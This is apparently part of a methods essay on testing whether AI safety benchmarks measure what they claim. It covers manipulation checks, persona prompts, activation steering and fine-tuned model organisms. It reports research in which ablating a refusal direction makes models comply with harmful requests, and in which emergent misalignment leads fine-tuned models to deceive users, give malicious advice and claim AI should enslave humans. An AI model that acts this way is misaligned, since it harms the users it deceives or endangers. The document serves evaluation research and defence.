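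Psychologists disagree about how much manipulation checks can do. *The Key Role of Manipulation Checks for Validity Control* treats them as a critical test of an experiment's premises that also pushes researchers towards better designs and theories. *Making inferential leaps* (2022) calls relying on them a "Band-Aid" and recommends testing how specific a manipulation is and trying to cast doubt on rival explanations. The two positions are compatible for benchmarks, because a check can show that the construct has changed, which the experiment needs, but can't show that nothing else has.

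### Safeguards

**An intervention needs an independent manipulation check.** Without one, a researcher cannot distinguish a change in the construct from the other two parts of the score change. The check should use different requests, a different kind of answer and a different judge from the benchmark, because otherwise the same side effects may move both. It should also measure behaviour where possible. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* warns that, when a procedure asks people to recall an event, a check may only show that they recalled one involving the intended state, not that the procedure produced that state in them. Similarly, a model told to be cautious will probably describe itself as cautious because the instruction is still in its context. Researchers can run the check in a separate conversation so that it does not affect the benchmark, though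 this separation is harder to arrange with people.

Checks can cause errors if researchers use them to discard data. Aronow and colleagues found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had dropped participants who failed a check given after the manipulation. They showed that this can bias the results even when equal numbers fail in every group, because different kinds of people may fail. The same can happen when researchers discard garbled answers from a steered model. Suppose the original model refuses 120 of 200 requests, or 60%. The steered model refuses the same 120 but produces nonsense on 40 requests that the original complied with. Dropping the nonsense leaves 120 refusals out of 160, or 75%, so refusal seems to have risen by 15 points when it has not changed. Researchers can detect this error because they have both models' answers to every request, whereas they cannot observe how a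 human participant would have responded in the other group. In this example, the original model also refused 75% of the 160 requests that remain.

If an intervention works through the construct, the benchmark and the check should move together as the intervention gets stronger. Suppose that at three strengths the check rises by 3, 6 and 9 points and the benchmark by 4, 8 and 12. At a fourth strength, the check's rise stays at 9, though it is far from its ceiling, and the benchmark's rise jumps to 30. The last 18 points probably did not come from the construct, but a researcher who tried only the fourth strength would have attributed all 30 to the construct. A smooth relation with strength is still weak evidence on its own, because side effects usually grow with strength too.

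An intervention must be compared with a control intervention of equal size, because some scores change whenever a model is disturbed. For example, if a refusal benchmark passes every answer that contains no harmful information, a model that has begun to produce nonsense will get a high safety score. The control serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial. For a steering vector, it can be a random direction of the same length; for a prompt, an equally long instruction about something irrelevant; and for fine-tuning, the same amount of training on neutral text.

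Vectors of equal size can disturb a model by different amounts. In a model with 4,096 activation dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with the direction for any particular trait, so it may disturb the model less than a vector aligned with something the model uses. A vector for an unrelated trait, such as formality, is therefore a stricter control. Random directions also differ in their effects, so one control is not enough.

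An intervention meant to raise refusal of harmful requests should leave some other measures unchanged, such as general knowledge, refusal of harmless requests and answer length. Testing these helps show whether something other than the construct contributed to the score change, and is the interventional counterpart of discriminant validity. The tests must be precise enough to rule out large changes: if knowledge falls by 1 point with a standard error of 3, the true fall could be nearly 7. The researcher also needs a theory to choose the tests, because some traits should change with the construct. For example, a model that gets better at recognising harm should also improve on other tests of recognising harm.

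**Adding and removing the trait.** Adding a trait and seeing the score rise shows that the intervention can push the score up, possibly by a route the model never uses in normal operation. Removing the trait and seeing the score fall is evidence that the ordinary score depended on it. The comparison also helps to separate out general disturbance, which should push the score the same way in both cases. If the specific effect simply reverses,

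specific effect = (change when added − change when removed) / 2

general disturbance = (change when added + change when removed) / 2

The assumption of a clean reversal may be wrong. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, studied 16 open models and found that the models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically and have a third signal for statements that are neither. Subtracting a truth direction therefore may not make a model treat statements as false. Other parts of the model may also compensate for what the researcher removes. A failure to reverse warrants further investigation but does not by itself refute the benchmark.

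### A rise of 20 points that does not support validity

Suppose a researcher adds a "refusal" vector to a model, and the model's score on a refusal benchmark rises from 60% to 80%. Adding random vectors of the same length raises the score by 12 points on average. As an independent check, the researcher tests the model on simulated office tasks in which it can carry out or decline a harmful instruction. The refusal vector raises the share it declines by 1 point, with a standard error of 2 points. The table compares this experiment with a hypothetical one that would support validity.

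| Change in percentage points | This experiment | A supportive experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, vector added | +20 | +20 |
| Benchmark, random directions | +12 | +1 |
| Benchmark, vector subtracted | +4 | −17 |
| Independent check, vector added | +1 (standard error 2) | +16 (standard error 2) |
| General knowledge, vector added | −9 | −1 |

The random directions suggest that 12 of the 20 points came from disturbing the model. Averaging the effects of adding and subtracting the vector gives the same estimate, (20 + 4)/2 = 12. The other 8 points depend on the vector's direction, but even these are uncertain, because if the effects of different random directions had a standard deviation of 5 points, about one in eighteen random directions would raise the score by 20 or more.

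The remaining 8 points could still come from the construct, from another trait or from the form of the answers. The check provides no clear evidence that the construct changed, since it rose by only 1 point, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +5. If the construct affects the check and the benchmark equally, an 8-point effect through the construct should have raised the check by 8 points, which is 3.5 standard errors above the observed change. Under that assumption, at most about 5 of the original 20 points came from the construct, and quite possibly none. The instrumental-variable estimate, 20 divided by 1, suggests that the benchmark rises 20 points for every point on the check, but the true change in the check could be zero or negative, so the data put no useful limits on this ratio.

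This result does not prove the benchmark invalid. If the tendency to refuse never changed, the experiment did not test whether the benchmark responds to it. The check may also be too insensitive to detect a change. If it responds only a fifth as strongly as the benchmark, 8 points on the benchmark would correspond to 1.6 on the check, well within the error. The researcher could test this by running the check on a model whose tendency to refuse is known to be very different. If the check separates that model from the original by 40 points, insensitivity is a poor explanation. The experiment is still evidence against one use of the benchmark, because a developer could gain 12 points by damaging a model in an arbitrary direction.

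### When the check is itself unvalidated

A researcher who uses a check to validate a benchmark must assume that the check measures the construct. If the check is itself an unvalidated test, it seems to need its own check, and so on. Lin describes a related problem in psychological studies of language models, where researchers treat the same output as both a measurement of a construct and the outcome of an experiment. If the measurement is poor, the causal conclusion is unsupported, and if the experiment is confounded, its results can make a poor measurement look good. For example, if a refusal benchmark and its check both depend on apologetic wording, a steering vector that only makes the model more apologetic would raise both scores, and the researcher would mistake this for confirmation.

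A check has an easier task than a benchmark, which weakens the objection somewhat. It only has to detect that one model has moved in a known direction, not rank fifty models from different developers or cover every kind of harm. A narrow test of behaviour may do that well even if nobody would accept it as a general measure of safety. Gulliksen's proposal to judge coaching by schoolwork worked the same way, since schoolwork is an imperfect measure of intellectual functioning but is affected by different things from the test.

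The better reply is to use several checks that have little in common. If each of three checks has a 30% chance of moving for the wrong reason, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three do so is 0.3³, or about 3%. If all three use the same judge and that judge causes the errors, the chance could be close to 30%. A researcher might combine simulated tasks that a program scores by what the model did, conversations that human raters grade, and a count of how often the model warns someone about a danger unprompted. This is Campbell and Fiske's argument for dissimilar methods, applied to changes within one model.

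When such checks disagree, the researcher still has to decide which of them failed, and may conclude that the construct is several things. Even agreement could come from a shared influence that nobody has thought of. For example, evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, might affect all of the checks if the intervention made the model suspect tests more often and behave better when it did.

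## Changing a model at run time with prompts and activation steering

A researcher can change how a language model behaves without altering its weights, either by adding text to the prompt or by adjusting the model's internal activations while it produces an answer (activation steering). The same model can be tested with and without the change, so a difference in scores can't come from a difference in size, training data or developer.

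Two runs of the same model can still differ by chance, because models usually choose words partly at random. *From Behavior to Mechanism*, a 2026 steering study, avoids this by making the model always choose its most likely next word, so that only the steering can make two answers differ. The study also includes a run with zero steering strength. If that run differs from the model's original answers, the software must be the cause.

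### Personas and graded instructions

A persona prompt describes a character for the model to play. Researchers can make one model answer like many different people by changing the description. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) used 50 short self-descriptions, including one of a person who keeps a salt-water aquarium and is allergic to peanuts. Combining these with five wordings of the instructions and five of the answer scale let each model answer a questionnaire as 1,250 different respondents. Correlations across a model's respondents are correlations within one model, because the weights are always the same.

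The researchers gave 18 models two questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, that measure the same five personality traits. The models rated each item separately, so they could not stay consistent with their earlier answers. For GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90. This was 0.48 higher than the average correlation between different traits, and the researchers had required a difference of at least 0.40. Training to follow instructions raised the average same-trait correlation from 0.00 in Llama 2 70B to 0.82 in the chat version of the same model.

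Serapio-García and colleagues then used prompts to request each trait at one of nine levels. The prompts drew on 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for low and high extraversion, with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". In eleven of the twelve models tested, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the questionnaire score was at least 0.80. Traits that the prompts did not target changed much less. Among the untargeted traits in one model, for instance, openness stayed near the middle of its five-point scale, although conscientiousness and neuroticism moved somewhat.

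Scores on the intended trait therefore changed in proportion to the strength of the instruction, while scores on other traits changed only slightly. This is what a valid test should show if the prompts really changed the model's personality. But the prompts and questionnaires share much of their vocabulary. A prompt for high agreeableness includes "cooperative", and one questionnaire item reads "I value cooperation over competition". A model that understood the words would agree with that item whether or not it had become more cooperative. Serapio-García and colleagues also correlated the personality scores with 11 other tests, including tests of aggression and creativity, but these were questionnaires too. The most independent evidence is that the prompts changed the social media posts that models wrote, though a model could produce that change just by writing in character.

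### Whether behaviour follows self-description

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether personas also change what models do. They told 12 models to be agreeable and measured sycophancy with moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. Each model answered a dilemma alone, then saw it again with a user's conflicting opinion, and they recorded whether it changed its answer. In a second experiment, they gave the models a persona with strong self-regulation and measured risk-taking with a card game. The player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, and each card can bring a gain or a loss.

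They then fitted regressions to predict from a model's scores whether it had been given the persona, since a score that the persona strongly affects should predict it. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds of an agreeable persona by about 52 (a coefficient of 3.95), while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. Across three wordings of the persona, the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, so a rise of one standard deviation increased the odds by at most 38%. Risk-taking did not reliably predict the self-regulation persona under any wording.

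The self-regulation persona also changed traits it did not target. It showed up more strongly in self-reported conscientiousness (coefficients of 4.2 to 4.8) than in self-reported self-regulation (2.2 to 2.9), and self-reported agreeableness and openness fell.

Han and colleagues conclude that personas change how models describe themselves more than how they behave. Their results are strong evidence against using a questionnaire to confirm that a persona has changed a trait, but they don't quite show that the trait stayed the same. The link between agreeableness and sycophancy comes from research on people and may not hold in models, and the sycophancy task might miss small changes. Personas clearly do change some behaviour. In an experiment by Fitz and colleagues, an unpleasant persona made GPT-4.1 do much worse on a test of moral judgement. The model may have been portraying a person with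 poor judgement. If so, the result would matter to a developer who planned to release the model with that prompt, but it would be weak evidence about the model without it.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), the same team with one new member, asked when self-reports do predict behaviour. They suspected that broad personality traits were part of the problem, since such traits predict particular actions poorly even in people. They therefore added questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which explains an action by the person's attitudes and intentions towards it. Alongside personality questions, such as whether the model is cautious, they asked whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in this particular game.

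The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks. In the within-session design, the model answered the self-report questions and did the task in one conversation. In the between-session design, it did them in separate conversations with the same settings. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings, including different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts, and correlated its self-reports with its behaviour across them. The table gives the average correlations within models, and its last column shows how closely a model's behaviour in one design matched its behaviour in the other.

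| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing about behaviour, even within a single conversation. The more specific questions predicted it better, but for sycophancy the relation disappeared once the model could no longer see its own answers. Self-reports of sycophancy were fairly similar in the two designs, with a correlation of 0.59, but the behaviour was not, so the questions themselves seem to have changed how the model behaved. For honesty, most of the relation remained. For implicit bias, a relation also remained, but in the reverse direction, with models making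 more stereotyped associations under the settings in which they stated a stronger intention to avoid them.

Small changes in settings may not alter a model's traits much, which would itself weaken the correlations. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 30 varied personas. The personas generally made self-reports more stable between conversations, but the correlation rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. Averaged over the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B showed a clear positive relation across separate conversations, with or without personas.

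A manipulation check in the same conversation as the benchmark can create the agreement that the check is supposed to test. If a researcher had asked these models about sycophancy and then measured it, the correlation of 0.47 would have looked like evidence of convergent validity.

### Models prompted to misbehave

A system prompt can also request a particular behaviour, which avoids the doubtful step from a personality trait to an action. Anthropic tested Bloom, one of its own evaluation tools, this way (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). Bloom takes a researcher's description of a behaviour, generates scenarios that might elicit it, and measures how often and how severely it occurs. The test compared ordinary Claude models with "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a known trait. Researchers usually create model organisms by training, but these were Claude models with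 system prompts that made them behave oddly.

Anthropic reports that Bloom separated the prompted models from the ordinary ones for nine of ten odd behaviours, all except self-promotion. According to Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess*, a summary of the tool, Anthropic's staff read the conversations and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the prompted one. If so, the intervention had created no difference for Bloom to find. Without the manual review, an independent manipulation check, this result would have looked like a failure of the tool.

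The other nine results are good evidence that Bloom's scores respond to the behaviours it is meant to measure. They are weaker evidence that it can rank ordinary models, because the prompts were designed to produce obvious behaviour and the differences between released models are usually smaller. Bloom's scenarios and the system prompts also both started from a written description of the same behaviour, so they may match each other better than a scenario would match a trait that emerged in training. Such a trait might appear only in situations nobody thought to describe.

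The direct effect on the answers is the most uncertain of the three parts of a score change caused by a prompt. An instruction can specify the answers that a benchmark rewards. The score then rises because the model follows instructions, and the same instruction may raise the score on any check that uses similar words.

### How a steering vector works

A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, called an activation. Steering changes these numbers directly, so the prompt doesn't need to mention the trait.

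The usual recipe needs two sets of text, such as harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. The researcher records the activations at one layer and subtracts one average from the other. As Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, write it, the difference-of-means vector is

w = average activation of positive examples − average activation of negative examples

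To strengthen the trait, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activation h:

h′ = h + αw

where α sets the strength, and a negative α weakens the trait. Ablation instead removes whatever part of the activation lies along the vector. If ŵ is w scaled to a length of 1, then

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

where h·ŵ is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in h and ŵ.

For example, suppose that activations had only two numbers and averaged (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Then w is (3, 4), with length 5, and ŵ is (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activation (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along the vector. Adding half of w gives (3.5, 3), while ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), whose component along the vector is zero. The average component for harmless requests is −0.2, so a variant of ablation sets the component to the negative examples' average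 instead of zero.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists several other ways to turn activations into a vector, and compares taking the activations from the instruction, the answer or both. The choice of layer also matters. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses layer 40, which is in the middle of the range where the activations best predict the behaviour and leaves half the network to act on the change.

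Researchers often use an automated search to choose the layer and strength. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tried every second layer between about a quarter and four-fifths of the way through each model, at whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. In a 32-layer model, that is about nine layers and six nonzero strengths, or about 54 settings. It discarded settings that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary requests, then kept the one that worked best on validation examples.

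Such a search is a reasonable way to find the strongest effect, but it can mislead someone who wants to validate a benchmark. If none of the 54 settings had any effect, and chance errors in the scores were independent with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best setting would still appear to raise the score by about 4.5 points. Searching on the benchmark's own items also favours settings that raise the score through side effects. Using the manipulation check to choose the setting before running the benchmark avoids both problems.

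In 2024, Andy Arditi and others showed that ablating a single direction in chat models' activations made them comply with harmful requests. Siu and colleagues note that adding the direction makes models refuse everything, including harmless requests. The direction therefore seems to control refusal itself rather than a judgement about harm. Both interventions would sharply change scores on a benchmark that counts refusals of harmful requests, but they would also sharply change scores on a benchmark of blanket caution. Later studies found that refusal involves several directions, so the single direction is better seen as a convenient way to control refusal than as a complete account of it.

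### Side effects on other safety measures

Siu and colleagues made a broad test of what else changes when researchers steer a model. They applied five steering methods to three small open models and measured the results on 18 datasets. They steered to suppress refusal, to reduce two kinds of hallucination and to reduce two kinds of bias, and looked at how all the other measures moved. They summarised the results as

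effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

with the first average over the datasets for the target and the second over all the others. Raising a target score from 0.80 to 0.90 closes half the gap to a perfect score, so effectiveness is 0.5. If four other scores change by 0, 0, 0 and 10 points, entanglement is 5 points, twice the average change, because squaring gives large changes more weight.

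Suppressing refusal worked best. The two best methods, both based on ablation, usually exceeded 50% effectiveness. Steering against bias never reached 20%, and steering against hallucination often did nothing. Side effects were common whatever the target. Measures of social behaviour, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to stay in the conversation, deteriorated by up to 76%, and suppressing refusal lowered scores for everyday moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination changed how often models agreed with left-wing or right-wing opinions, by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. (The conference abstract of *SteeringSafety* gives 21% and 19%.)

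Reasoning scores, by contrast, hardly moved, with entanglement below 2% in every case. A researcher looking for unwanted effects would probably check general knowledge and reasoning first. In these experiments, that check would have made the steering look precise even though sycophancy or political opinions changed a good deal.

The side effects also depended on the model and the method. Suppressing refusal made Llama 3.1 8B much more biased and worse at moral judgement, but had little effect on either in Qwen 2.5 7B. Two methods of steering Llama against making up facts had opposite effects on its tendency to contradict the text it was given. The two methods' vectors have the same label but evidently change different things. A benchmark that responded to only one of them would be hard to judge, because the label doesn't show which vector changed the construct.

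The filter on changes to ordinary predictions helped limit side effects, and removing it often more than doubled entanglement. Applying the vector only to prompts that resembled those it was meant for reduced side effects further, usually without weakening the main effect, but did not eliminate them.

Siu and colleagues do not claim to know why the side effects occur, but they suggest that models may store many traits in overlapping patterns of activation, so that a push along one direction moves several traits at once. It is also possible that some of the traits really are related. A model that has lost its inclination to refuse may also be less inclined to disagree with users, in which case the change in the construct would itself have lowered the sycophancy score. Either way, steering leaves the contribution of other traits uncertain, and researchers need to measure many of them to estimate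 it.

### Steering that follows the answer labels

Many benchmarks and the examples used to build many steering vectors are multiple-choice, so a vector could raise a score by making the model prefer a particular answer letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this with questions about whether behaviour in a given setting is taboo, normal or expected. They built vectors from examples in which A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then kept each vector fixed and changed only what the letters stood for. When A stands for "expected", a vector towards "expected" should favour A if it works through meaning, but C if it works through the letter.

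The table shows results averaged over four models and several pairs of labels. Each figure is the change in the log-odds of the target answer relative to the answer the vector points away from, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length. The target answer is identified by its original letter in the middle column and by its meaning in the last.

| What A, B and C stand for | Change towards the original letter | Change towards the original meaning |
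|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, steering multiplied the odds of the target answer by about 100. Because the letter and the meaning corresponded to the same answer, this result doesn't show which of them the vectors affected. After every reassignment, the vectors pushed harder towards the old letter than towards the intended meaning, and in two cases they pushed against that meaning.

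One can estimate the two influences separately by assuming that they add. Across all six assignments, each meaning is paired with each letter equally often, so averaging cancels any preference for letters in the last column and any preference for meanings in the middle column. The averages are 3.60 for letters and 1.02 for meaning. Their sum, 4.62, nearly matches the original effect of 4.63. On this estimate, nearly four-fifths of the apparent success came from the letters.

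In this first test, each letter always appeared in the same row, so Gao and colleagues also varied the row order and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. In all four models, the steering followed the option's place in the alphabet or number series more than its row, although replacing the letters weakened the effect. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the steering also followed this place more than the option's meaning, but in Qwen it followed the meaning more.

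The letter preference arose late in processing. When the researchers built the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options, the effect on letters fell by 98%. In the usual vector, a component with 15% of the squared length accounted for 96% of the effect. Removing that component did not make the rest of the vector any better at shifting the model's choices according to their meaning, so removing a fault from a vector does not necessarily make it a good intervention.

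Steering does not always work through letters. On judgements about whether everyday actions are good or bad, the vectors' effects tracked the meaning more than the letters under all five reassignments. Researchers have to run the test to know which applies.

Multiple-choice results may also fail to hold for free answers. Gao and colleagues applied published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to two Llama 2 chat models and had three language-model judges score their written answers. The refusal vector greatly raised the preference for the refusing option in multiple-choice questions but did not increase refusal in the written answers. The sycophancy vector clearly increased sycophancy in the written answers but not in the multiple-choice questions. Only the hallucination vector worked in both formats, so a multiple-choice manipulation check would have misled a researcher about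 the other two.

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked a small Llama model whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model always said that it followed, even for "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice". They then built a vector from the difference between correct and incorrect answers. When they applied it only to the kinds of question the model had been getting wrong, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%, which would have been easy to mistake for a complete success.

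Then they applied the same vector to questions the model had almost always answered correctly, and accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The vector had made the model answer "contradiction" whether or not there was one. The correct answer for a contradiction was always that label, so in this model the difference between correct and incorrect answers was mostly a difference between labels. The same could happen with a safety benchmark in which the safe option is usually "no". Testing the vector on questions where the safe answer is "yes" would reveal the problem.

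A vector may also amplify whatever answer the model already favours. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports experiments with a vector built to favour correct answers, run on BBQ and on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions. The vector favoured whichever answer, correct or wrong, the model had initially given the higher probability. The same vector could therefore appear to improve a model that is mostly right and to harm one that is mostly wrong, even if it changed neither model's bias. On multiple-choice tests, the direct effect of steering on the answers is thus as uncertain as that of a prompt.

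### How steering compares with prompting

Wu and colleagues compared prompting with activation steering on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma models. Each model responded to ordinary instructions while a prompt or a steering vector pushed it to mention a concept. A language model then scored each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which falls sharply if any of them is low. For example, a response with scores of 2, 2 and 0.2 gets 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 5) = 0.5.

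Prompting scored 0.894 on average and difference-of-means steering scored 0.239. The best steering method, which learns its vector by training, scored 0.543. Increasing the steering strength to get a larger effect always made the models worse at following the instruction. The comparison may not hold for every safety trait, because inserting a topic into a response is different from making a model more honest, and both models were small. Steering works well for suppressing refusal, for example.

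If the result carries over, prompts will often change a model's behaviour more than vectors do, and with less damage. But prompts work by describing the desired behaviour, which makes a higher score hard to interpret. A vector built without answer options gives the model no such description, but it may be too weak to test the benchmark or may disturb other traits. A benchmark has more support if its score responds to both methods than if it responds to only one, because role-play from a persona prompt and general disturbance from a vector are unlikely to affect the score in the same way.

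Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a passage of text. Two of the best were difference of means and a linear probe, which learns a direction that separates passages with the concept from passages without it. Given one passage of each kind, the probe would rank the one with the concept higher about 94% of the time. Yet steering with the probe's direction scored only 0.098, less than half the score for difference of means. A direction can therefore detect a concept well and give almost no control over it. If a researcher finds a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers, adds it to a model and sees no change on an honesty benchmark, the more likely explanation may be that the model's honesty did not change, rather than that the benchmark missed a change.

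## Adding a trait by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. A researcher can use it to give a model a known trait, such as a readiness to deceive, then test whether a safety benchmark detects the trait. The prompt doesn't have to describe the trait, so a change in the score is harder to dismiss as role-play. But fine-tuning is a fat-handed intervention, meaning one that affects more than its target, because training on almost anything can change a model's style, knowledge and caution at once.

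### Matched controls, sensitivity and specificity

To separate the trait from these other changes, researchers compare the model organism with a matched control. This is a second copy of the same model, trained with the same settings on similar data that lacks the feature meant to produce the trait. If training has the same general effect on both copies, then

organism's score − original's score = effect of the trait + general effect of training

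control's score − original's score = general effect of training

and the difference between organism and control is the effect of the trait.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with a control, rather than with the original model, can change the result a good deal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) trained one copy of GPT-4o on code with security flaws and another on secure code. The original model scored 75.5% on TruthfulQA, the insecure-code model 63.5% and the secure-code model 83.0%. The flawed code therefore apparently lowered the score by 19.5 points rather than 12, because the general effect of training had hidden some of the loss. Comparing only with the original model can also overstate the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) gave Qwen3-235B the same two kinds of training and had a judge rate its answers to open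 questions from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning how well they fit with good intentions towards people. The average rating fell from 93.1 to 61.0 after training on insecure code and to 82.1 after training on secure code, so about a third of the first decline came from training in general.

In such an experiment, a benchmark should be both sensitive and specific, as those terms are used in medical testing. Sensitivity is its ability to detect the trait when the trait is present, and specificity is its ability to avoid mistaking the effects of irrelevant training for the trait. If a benchmark flags 18 of 20 organisms and 6 of 20 controls, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 70%. With only one organism and one control, a sensitive benchmark should separate the two, and a specific one should score the control about the same as the original model.

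Costa and Vicente also used a measure with poor specificity. They told GPT-4o to play 100 characters and answer a moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. The original model chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers, the secure-code control for 48% and the insecure-code model for 73%, so more than half of the shift towards extreme answers came from harmless training. On a personality questionnaire, the control gave extreme answers 27% of the time, close to the original model's 30%, while the insecure-code model reached 60%. Extreme answers were therefore a much more specific sign of the harmful training on the personality questionnaire.

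### What harmless training does to safety scores

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on versions of two general instruction-and-answer collections that contained no safety-related questions. In every case, the model fulfilled substantially more of the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench after fine-tuning than before. A benchmark user who compared only the original and the fine-tuned model could easily conclude that the data contained something harmful.

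The size of the effect also depended on chance. In the most extreme case, five training runs that differed only in their random seed gave harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82. This 9-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points, so one organism and one control could differ by up to about 11 points by chance, while the averages of five organisms and five controls would usually differ by no more than 5. Researchers who train a single model of each kind can therefore detect only large effects.

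Fraser and colleagues then trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions. Harmfulness rose much less than after training on the human-written answers, which suggests that the novelty of the data causes most of the increase. A control trained on the model's own writing would therefore underestimate how much harmfulness an organism gains just from being trained on unfamiliar text.

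A fine-tuned model can also lose the ability to answer safety questions. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on several tasks, including a multiple-choice science test and a set of yes-or-no questions. Some models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a widely used model for classifying unsafe text, judged many of these replies unsafe even though they offered little help with the request, so a loss of capability looked like a loss of safety. Subtracting the score of a control trained on the same answer format would remove this error, because the control would give the same meaningless replies. But the benchmark still couldn't detect the trait, because neither model's replies would contain evidence of it.

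### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests that the assistant answered with insecure code, without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave malicious advice, deceived users and asserted that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two of their controls. One used secure code, and the other used the same insecure answers but changed the requests to give the user a legitimate reason for wanting them, such as testing a security scanner. Neither control model became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second control is an unusually close match because only the apparent intent behind the answers differs.

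Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same pattern with advice. They trained GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, and the correct ones did not. They also found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that was active in all the misaligned models and seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model produced misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed it. Fine-tuning and adding the direction, two quite different interventions, thus had similar effects on the same questions.

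The finding is useful for validation because the training examples cover only one narrow activity. If benchmarks of deception, power-seeking and refusal measured the same trait, training that greatly worsened one score should worsen the others too.

### Compliance and misalignment

Schreiber and Goldstein ran several benchmarks on their versions of GPT-4o. Higher scores are better on every benchmark. In the alignment benchmark, which they created, models complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would".

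| Benchmark | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | 84.6% | 80.8% | 66.9% |
| Alignment benchmark | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| StrongREJECT, refusals | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every score except refusal by at least 13 points relative to the control. The model still refused almost every harmful request, even though it had become much more deceptive. This contrast is a little less clear than it looks because StrongREJECT is nearly saturated. Its failure rate rose from 1.0% to 1.9%, nearly doubling the odds of failure, while the odds of failing the deception test rose by a factor of 2.7. Refusal might have declined more on requests that the original model refused less reliably.

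For comparison, Betley and colleagues also made "jailbroken" models by fine-tuning on data in which 2% of the examples showed the assistant complying with a harmful request and the rest were harmless. *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, an analysis by the safety researcher yongzx, reports that the insecure-code models refused harmful requests more often than the jailbroken ones but were less safe on the other measures.

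Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested an even more compliant model, a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every query, with no refusal training. They asked it 44 questions that might bring out malicious answers, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and only in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. A model can therefore be willing to help with almost anything while rarely volunteering harmful ideas.

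These results are strong evidence against treating compliance with harmful requests and misalignment as one trait. On a refusal benchmark, the insecure-code model would score nearly full marks and the helpful-only model very low. A test of malice in ordinary conversation would rank them in the opposite order. Averaging the two scores could make the models look equally safe, although a company would need quite different precautions to use them. The helpful-only model might help a criminal who asked, while the insecure-code model might deceive a customer who had asked for nothing harmful.

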